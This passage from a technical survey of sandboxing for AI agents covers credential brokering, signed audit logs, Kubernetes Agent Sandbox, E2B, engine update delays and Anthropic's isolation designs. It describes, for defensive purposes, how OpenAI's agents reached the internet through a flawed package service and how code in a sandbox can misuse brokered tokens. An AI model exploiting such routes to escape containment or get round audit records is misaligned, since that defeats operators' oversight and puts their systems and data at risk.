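Docker's *Why AI Agents Need Isolation* (2026) describes the same basic method in Docker Sandboxes. The key stays on the host, the microVM holds a placeholder, and a proxy replaces the authentication header in outgoing requests. A team can package allowed domains, credentials and tools in a reusable specification called a kit. Docker Sandboxes runs on macOS, Windows and Linux, while Tracekit Box needs a Linux host with KVM.

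Tracekit Box's additions concern leaks and records. Its proxy blocks the placeholder everywhere except in the approved header when it can read the traffic. The proxy also removes the real key from responses in case a server repeats it. Tracekit Box refuses to start if a workspace file contains the key.

Tracekit Box keeps records through a separate program called a signer, which code in the microVM cannot reach. The signer approves or rejects each outgoing connection before the proxy makes it, and adds a signed entry to a chain in which any later change is detectable. It does the same for commands started from the host and for each file the operator copies back into the project. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box refuses further commands and connections. The operator can export the record at the end, and anyone can check it without access to the original machine.

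Ghosh's demonstration run produced 102 signed records, 46 of which were decisions. An auditor can use such records to check that nobody edited the log afterwards, but not that the agent behaved well. For an encrypted connection without a bound secret, the record contains little more than the server's name. The signer in Ghosh's tests ran under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box, so another program under that account could have forged entries. Running the signer under its own account and adding a witness on another machine would give stronger evidence.

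Ghosh writes that, as far as he knows, none of four comparable sandboxes keeps credentials out while letting the agent use them. Claude Code, which builds its sandbox on one of the four (Anthropic's sandbox-runtime), now does this through masking. His comparison also leaves out Docker Sandboxes. The signed record is therefore Tracekit Box's more distinctive feature. Tracekit Box is a first version, and the evidence for it comes from its developer. It passed all 13 of his end-to-end checks, and automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which he fixed.

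### What a brokered credential still permits

A placeholder prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the access it provides. While the sandbox runs, any code in it can send requests that the proxy will authenticate. If the GitHub token has the necessary permissions, an agent can delete branches by mistake, or a malicious package can copy private code into a public repository, and GitHub will accept the requests because they are valid and come from the right account.

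Brokering would not by itself have stopped the Cowork leak either, because that upload used a key the attacker supplied. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box doesn't evaluate what is sent to an allowed host, so a similar upload would probably get through. The record might show the upload's path and size, which would help an investigator. Cowork's fix works because it rejects every credential except the expected one.

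A service may also return new secrets. If a token has permission to create other tokens, an agent can use it to get a new working key, and a proxy that searches only for known keys won't remove the new one before the response reaches the sandbox.

The operator can reduce all of these risks by limiting what the token allows. A token that can read one repository is far less useful to an attacker than the developer's own login. Cowork gives each virtual machine a token with reduced rights that Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. With brokering, code in the sandbox never holds the key, so it can't use the key after the sandbox stops.

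### Allowed services as part of the boundary

In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flawed service that supplied software packages. The service was meant to let them install what they needed without direct internet access.

In TechRadar, the head of Coder blames configuration and argues that the incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". He gives the network boundary 2 out of 4 on the taxonomy's scale, but concedes that he had too little public information to score most of the environment. His company sells products that customers would compare on such a scale.

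OpenAI's technical report supports defining a sandbox's boundary more broadly, to include every service the sandbox can reach. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access to the internet was not enough, because the sandbox could reach shared services that had their own routes to it. The flaws in the package service were previously unknown, so a review of the sandbox's settings would not have found them.

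Configuration still determines how far an attacker can get through a flawed service. A package server needs to contact only a few registries, and a firewall outside the server can enforce that limit even after an attacker takes control of it. The Coder argument therefore explains why the damage spread better than it explains how the damage began. OpenAI is addressing both problems by isolating, restricting or replacing the services that risky code can reach, and by adding cluster-wide network controls that work independently of those around each sandbox.

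An operator can apply the same reasoning to a short list of allowed domains. For each entry, she needs to know what the server lets strangers store, what it can contact, and who installs its updates. If the agent needs only a fixed set of packages, she can put them in the image and leave the package server off the list.

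## What does an orchestrated isolation system do that a launcher does not?

A launcher's work ends when it returns the result of a tool call. An orchestrated isolation system also builds the image, installs the isolator, finds a machine with enough memory and removes whatever a crash leaves behind, and it does this for many sandboxes at once. With a launcher on a laptop, the developer does these jobs herself. No standard defines the boundary between the two, and the terms only describe who is responsible for what.

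| Duty | Launcher | Orchestrated isolation system |
|---|---|---|
| Building and verifying images | Uses the image named in the request | Builds images, checks their origin and decides which ones sandboxes may use |
| Placing sandboxes on machines | Uses its own machine | Picks a machine with free memory and the right isolator |
| Warm pools and snapshots | Starts each sandbox on request | Keeps started sandboxes or saved states ready |
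| Quotas | Limits one sandbox | Also limits each customer's total |
| Separation of tenants | Relies on the sandbox itself | Adds separate permissions, networks and storage for each customer |
| Network and identity policy | Applies one request's settings | Holds shared rules and can change them for running sandboxes |
| Sandboxes orphaned by a crash | Looks for leftovers on its own machine | Compares a stored list with what is running |
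| Engine updates | Uses whatever version is installed | Tracks versions and moves sandboxes to updated machines |
| Audit records | Returns one result | Records who started each sandbox, with what settings, and when it ended |

Few products perform all nine duties. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for Kubernetes, doesn't build images and relies on gVisor or Kata for isolation, though Kubernetes' *Overview* calls it a "sandbox orchestrator".

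A launcher can also call an orchestrated system instead of docker. Crabbox's *Agent Sandbox Provider* describes a tool that requests a sandbox from Agent Sandbox, copies the developer's project into it, runs her command and returns the sandbox. Crabbox tracks which sandbox belongs to which project, while Kubernetes and Agent Sandbox run the sandbox.

### One developer and a thousand sessions

Suppose a developer's agent runs one command at a time in a Docker container on her laptop. If the launcher crashes, at most one container keeps running, and she can delete it by hand. She has one machine and no other users, so she doesn't need placement, shared quotas or tenant separation.

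Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 customers a container with a 512 MiB memory limit and spreads the containers over 20 machines. Together, the containers can use up to 500 GiB. A single process starts them all, keeps the list of which container belongs to which customer in its own memory, and then crashes.

The containers keep running, but the list is gone. If the restarted process still has the addresses of the 20 machines, it can search them for containers with its label, but the label doesn't show whether a customer is still using a container. Deleting every container it finds would destroy customers' work, while deleting none would let abandoned containers accumulate. At 100 abandoned containers per crash, ten crashes could tie up as much memory as the whole service needs. A customer who reconnects may also get a second container while the first is still writing to the same files.

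Bwrap has an option to kill a sandbox when its launcher dies, which would prevent leftover sandboxes. But with 50 sessions on each machine, a launcher crash would end all 50.

An orchestrated system stores its list of sandboxes and their expiry times outside any process that may crash. After a restart, it compares the list with what is running and removes only the sandboxes that have expired. A developer could add a database, expiry times and a clean-up loop to a launcher, which would make it an orchestrator.

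### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (November 2025) announced Agent Sandbox as an official Kubernetes subproject. Kubernetes already had tools for running identical copies of a web server and numbered sets of databases, but an agent needs a single sandbox that keeps its files, and that sandbox is idle most of the time. Operators could combine three existing resources for each agent, but Kubernetes (2026) calls managing that at scale "an operational nightmare".

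The project's central idea is the Sandbox resource, a record in the cluster's database that describes one sandbox:

```
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: session-417
spec:
  shutdownTime: "2026-10-07T18:00:00Z"
  shutdownPolicy: Delete
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: shell
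        image: registry.example/shop-tests@sha256:DIGEST
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 512Mi}
```

A controller, a program running in the cluster, reads this record and creates a matching pod. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a machine, which starts the container. The controller keeps comparing records with pods, so if someone deletes the pod, the controller creates another.

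The runtimeClassName line selects the isolation by naming a RuntimeClass, which the administrator links to an OCI runtime installed on the machines, such as gVisor's runsc or Kata's. Changing the name can move the sandbox from gVisor's user-space kernel to a Kata virtual machine. Kubernetes publishes an example that uses Kata on Microsoft's cloud. If the line is missing, as it is in the shortest example in the project's overview, the pod gets the cluster's default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers on the host's kernel.

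Administrators can close this gap with an admission policy, a rule that the cluster checks before it accepts a record. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any Sandbox that runs as root, mounts a host directory, lacks processor and memory limits, or doesn't use gVisor. It makes the cluster fail closed for every request, whereas a launcher can do so only for its own calls. The administrator has to install the policy separately. It also requires settings specific to Google's clusters and rejects Kata, so operators elsewhere have to edit it. The project's tests confirm that the cluster refuses 17 kinds of unsafe configuration, but they don't measure how well gVisor contains an attack.

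An administrator writes the network rules once, in a template that many sandboxes share. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, if the template has no rules of its own, sandboxes can reach the whole public internet but not internal addresses or the service that hands out cloud credentials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a stricter design in which sandboxes normally have no external access.

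A change to a template's network rules applies to running sandboxes as well as new ones. If an operator learns that data is leaking through an allowed address, she can block that address in 1,000 sessions with one edit. With a launcher that fixed each container's network at creation, she would have to find and change every container.

Ordinary Kubernetes permissions, quotas and namespaces (named sections of the cluster, not Linux namespaces) also apply, as Kubernetes' *Documentation* notes. If each customer has a namespace with a 5 GiB quota, each can run at most ten of the 512 MiB sandboxes, however many requests their agent makes.

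### Crash recovery in Agent Sandbox

If the controller crashes, the 1,000 pods keep running because the machines run them independently. The records remain in the cluster's database. Each shutdownTime is a fixed date and time, not a timer in the controller's memory, so the restarted controller can remove any sandboxes that expired while it was down.

A crash of the company's own service is harder to recover from. The controller still works, but it has no record of which customers have left. Without a shutdownTime, a Sandbox "never expires and lives until it is explicitly deleted", according to Kubernetes. The service therefore has to set an expiry time, for example an hour ahead, and extend it while the customer is active. If the service crashes and nobody restarts it, every sandbox ends within the hour.

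By default, the controller deletes an expired pod but keeps the Sandbox record and any storage volumes that belong to it. This lets a customer recover files, but it also leaves source code and possibly passwords on disk until someone deletes the record. Setting shutdownPolicy to Delete, as in the example, removes the record and its volumes as well.

This command lists each sandbox with its runtime and expiry time:

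```
kubectl get sandboxes -A -o custom-columns=\
'NAME:.metadata.name,RUNTIME:.spec.podTemplate.spec.runtimeClassName,ENDS:.spec.shutdownTime'
```

"<none>" under RUNTIME means the sandbox uses the cluster's default runtime. Under ENDS, it means the Sandbox itself has no expiry time. The expiry time of a sandbox from a warm pool can be in a separate record, the claim, so the operator has to check that as well.

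### Warm pools and snapshots

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes that the system starts before anyone needs them. In Agent Sandbox, the administrator specifies a template and a pool size, and the controller keeps that many sandboxes running. When a user or program creates a SandboxClaim, the controller hands over a sandbox from the pool and starts a replacement.

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Kubernetes says a new pod starts in about a second. Agent Sandbox's *agent-sandbox* (2026), a different project with nearly the same name, gives 15 to 60 seconds for a new pod and under 100 milliseconds for one from a pool. The higher figure probably includes downloading an image or waiting for a free machine. InfoQ (2026) reports Google's claim that its managed version starts 300 sandboxes per second, each in less than a second. At that rate, 1,000 sessions would take a little over three seconds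 to start. All these figures come from the projects and companies themselves.

A one-second wait hardly matters at the start of an hour-long session, but it matters more in reinforcement learning, where a training run may use a new sandbox for each of many thousands of short attempts. But a pool of 100 waiting sandboxes that each reserve 512 MiB takes up 50 GiB of memory before anyone uses one.

A waiting sandbox can't contain anything specific to its future user. If a claim in Agent Sandbox sets an environment variable or requests its own storage, the controller has to start a new sandbox, which loses the time saving. By default, templates don't allow claims to do either. An operator who wants fast starts has to deliver a user's settings after the claim, for example over the network.

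A snapshot saves the memory and device state of a paused virtual machine to disk. The VMM can later load it and resume from the same point, with programs already running and libraries already in memory. A stored snapshot uses disk space rather than the memory a warm pool would use. But every copy starts with identical memory, including any password or random-number seed the machine held when the snapshot was taken. The operator should take the snapshot before any secret enters the machine, and each copy needs new random seeds.

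Agent Sandbox's suspend function is more limited than a snapshot. The Kubernetes project says idle sandboxes can "resume exactly where they left off", but the API reference describes a new pod that reattaches the old storage. This preserves files on that storage but not running programs, so an agent that had started a web server before the pause has to start it again.

### E2B

Operators can also install E2B, the Firecracker-based sandbox service, themselves. Its orchestrator starts and manages the sandboxes, as Agent Sandbox's controller does. In Agent Sandbox, each record can specify a runtime, but E2B always uses Firecracker, and a setting in the orchestrator determines which Firecracker build.

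According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, E2B maintains its own builds of Firecracker. A May 2026 build fixes a fault in saving and restoring a microVM's disk state, the kind of problem an operator takes on by using snapshots.

An operator who installs E2B gets a separate kernel for each sandbox without having to choose a runtime, so there is no setting like Kubernetes's `runtimeClassName` to forget. But she depends on E2B's developers for new versions of Firecracker unless she changes the build herself. Customers of the hosted service can't see which build they are using.

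### How quickly products adopt engine updates

Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined how long a security fix takes to get from an engine, the program that does the isolating, to the product an operator installs. In 23 of 24 cases involving runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, developers released the fix on the day they published the flaw. Developers usually hold back the announcement until the fix is ready, so the zero delay doesn't show that they worked quickly, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov call it an artefact of the data.

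The products differed far more. The table shows their state in May 2026.

| Product | Engine version | Known flaws left unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Current release | None |
| Daytona, default installation | The runc supplied with Docker 29 | None |
| microsandbox | A new libkrun every one to three months | None published |
| E2B, self-hosted | The same Firecracker build for 399 days | A potential escape, for at least 44 days |
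| Arrakis | The same Cloud Hypervisor version for 471 days | A leak of host data, for at least 90 days, and a potential escape, for at least 7 |
| E2B, hosted | Not public | Unknown |

The number of days since a fix became available is a better measure of risk than the age of a version, which overstates the danger. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which 12 newer releases came out, but for most of that time nobody had published a serious flaw in the version Arrakis used. Arrakis did badly even when measured from the release of the fix, because its developers had hard-coded the version number in an installation script and had no routine for updating it.

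A product with stronger isolation isn't necessarily more up to date. Arrakis, which gives each sandbox its own kernel, had an outdated engine, while Daytona, which uses containers, had a current one. Daytona relies on Docker, whose packages include a recent runc. An operator who instead installed runc from Ubuntu 24.04's archive would have lacked fixes for three container escape vulnerabilities published in November 2025, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add to its older version.

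Orchestration doesn't guarantee that the isolation engine gets updated. If a product bundles its engine, the product's maintainers have to update it, and they may not. A developer whose launcher calls docker gets a new runc with her ordinary updates. Agent Sandbox doesn't bundle gVisor or Kata, so whoever maintains the cluster's machines has to update those runtimes.

Installing a new engine also doesn't change sandboxes that are already running. On a machine with 50 sessions, the operator has to stop placing new sandboxes there, suspend the sessions or wait for them to end, and then update and restart. An orchestrated system can do this across 20 machines in turn, while the rest of them keep serving customers.

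Images have the same problem. If an administrator adds a security fix to an Agent Sandbox template, the controller never replaces claimed sandboxes, and by default it also leaves unclaimed ones in the pool. With 50 old sandboxes in the pool, up to 50 more customers can receive the unfixed image. A pool setting called Recreate replaces the unclaimed sandboxes at once, but starts are slower until the pool is full again.

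### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of three products, depending on where the code runs and who uses it.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| Isolation | gVisor container | Operating-system sandbox | Full virtual machine |
| Expected user | Anyone | A developer | An office worker |
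| User files at risk | Only those in the session | The project folder | The folders the user shares |
| Cost of starting | A container start | Very low | A virtual machine's boot |

The chat service claude.ai runs code for strangers on shared machines, so Anthropic has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers apart. The service deletes the files at the end of each session. Of the three products, this one most needs an orchestrated system. Anthropic says its security work before launch went mostly into network settings, authentication between internal services, and orchestration. It spent less effort on gVisor because others had already tested it against capable attackers.

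Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, and Anthropic expects the developer to understand shell commands well enough to judge exceptions. That expectation has limits, since experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often.

Cowork's users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't rely on their approval. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user shares and Claude's own settings folder. The user can make each shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

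At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept the code execution inside. Anthropic considers the security loss minimal because the virtual machine still confines the commands. It also moved local tool servers out, so they run unconfined, as they do in Claude Code.

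The strong boundary also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that these logs are not equivalent to live monitoring. Audit logging has to be designed separately, and a stronger sandbox can make the records harder to collect.

Cowork also shows that strong isolation and orchestration are separate choices. It gives a user a full virtual machine on their own computer, with no cluster to manage. Docker Sandboxes does much the same. The agent has administrator rights inside a microVM and can work on a private copy of the project while the original stays read-only.

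### The control plane as a target

The control plane is the software that manages a cluster and its sandboxes. It can start programs on every machine and change every customer's network rules. An attacker who takes it over can start a privileged container on any machine without having to escape from a sandbox.

A single edit can close a leak for 1,000 sessions, but a mistaken edit can also open a leak in all of them. Removing Agent Sandbox's resource definitions deletes every sandbox in the cluster, according to its installation guide. Management software can also switch off protections that the underlying engine supports, as Daytona's runner, described earlier, does.

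The control plane needs updates too. Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1* formally introduced Agent Sandbox only in February 2026, and the project's documentation now refers to version 1.0.2. A test release in between, version 0.5.0rc1, changed the format of the records. According to the release notes, operators couldn't yet convert existing records and had to start with a clean installation. A developer with one sandbox would gain little from that work.

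The published research doesn't settle how serious the risk is. Podala Narasimha assumes that attackers control the agent completely but that the control plane is trustworthy, and reports no measurements. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks on the control plane from their comparison. Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts Kata, quotes a speaker who warns that code escaping from an ordinary container can attack other customers and the control plane. The warning supports giving each sandbox its own kernel, but the foundation has an interest in that conclusion.

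Operators can make the control plane harder to reach from a sandbox. Podala Narasimha recommends giving sandboxes no cluster credentials and giving agents no network route to the server that accepts the cluster's commands. Agent Sandbox withholds those credentials by default when it creates a sandbox from a template, but when someone creates a Sandbox directly, its record has to turn them off, as the example above does.

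Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the objection. In its products, gVisor, system-call filters and virtual machines held, while the parts its own engineers had written around them failed, including the proxy in the Cowork leak. This is one company's account of its own incidents, and widely used software also fails, as the October kernel flaw showed. But an orchestrator adds many parts around the isolators it manages, and most of these parts are newer than the isolators.

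For one person on one machine, a launcher that fails closed is usually a better choice than an orchestrated system. It has fewer parts to attack, and its user can see every sandbox it starts. With podman or bwrap, it doesn't need a daemon with root privileges. A user who wants a separate kernel can use a microVM product on the same machine.

A company that runs code for strangers must do more than launch isolated environments. If it uses only launchers, its engineers will end up writing their own control plane to handle placement, quotas and clean-up, and few people outside the company will have examined it. An existing orchestrated system is a safer starting point, provided someone has time to configure and update it.
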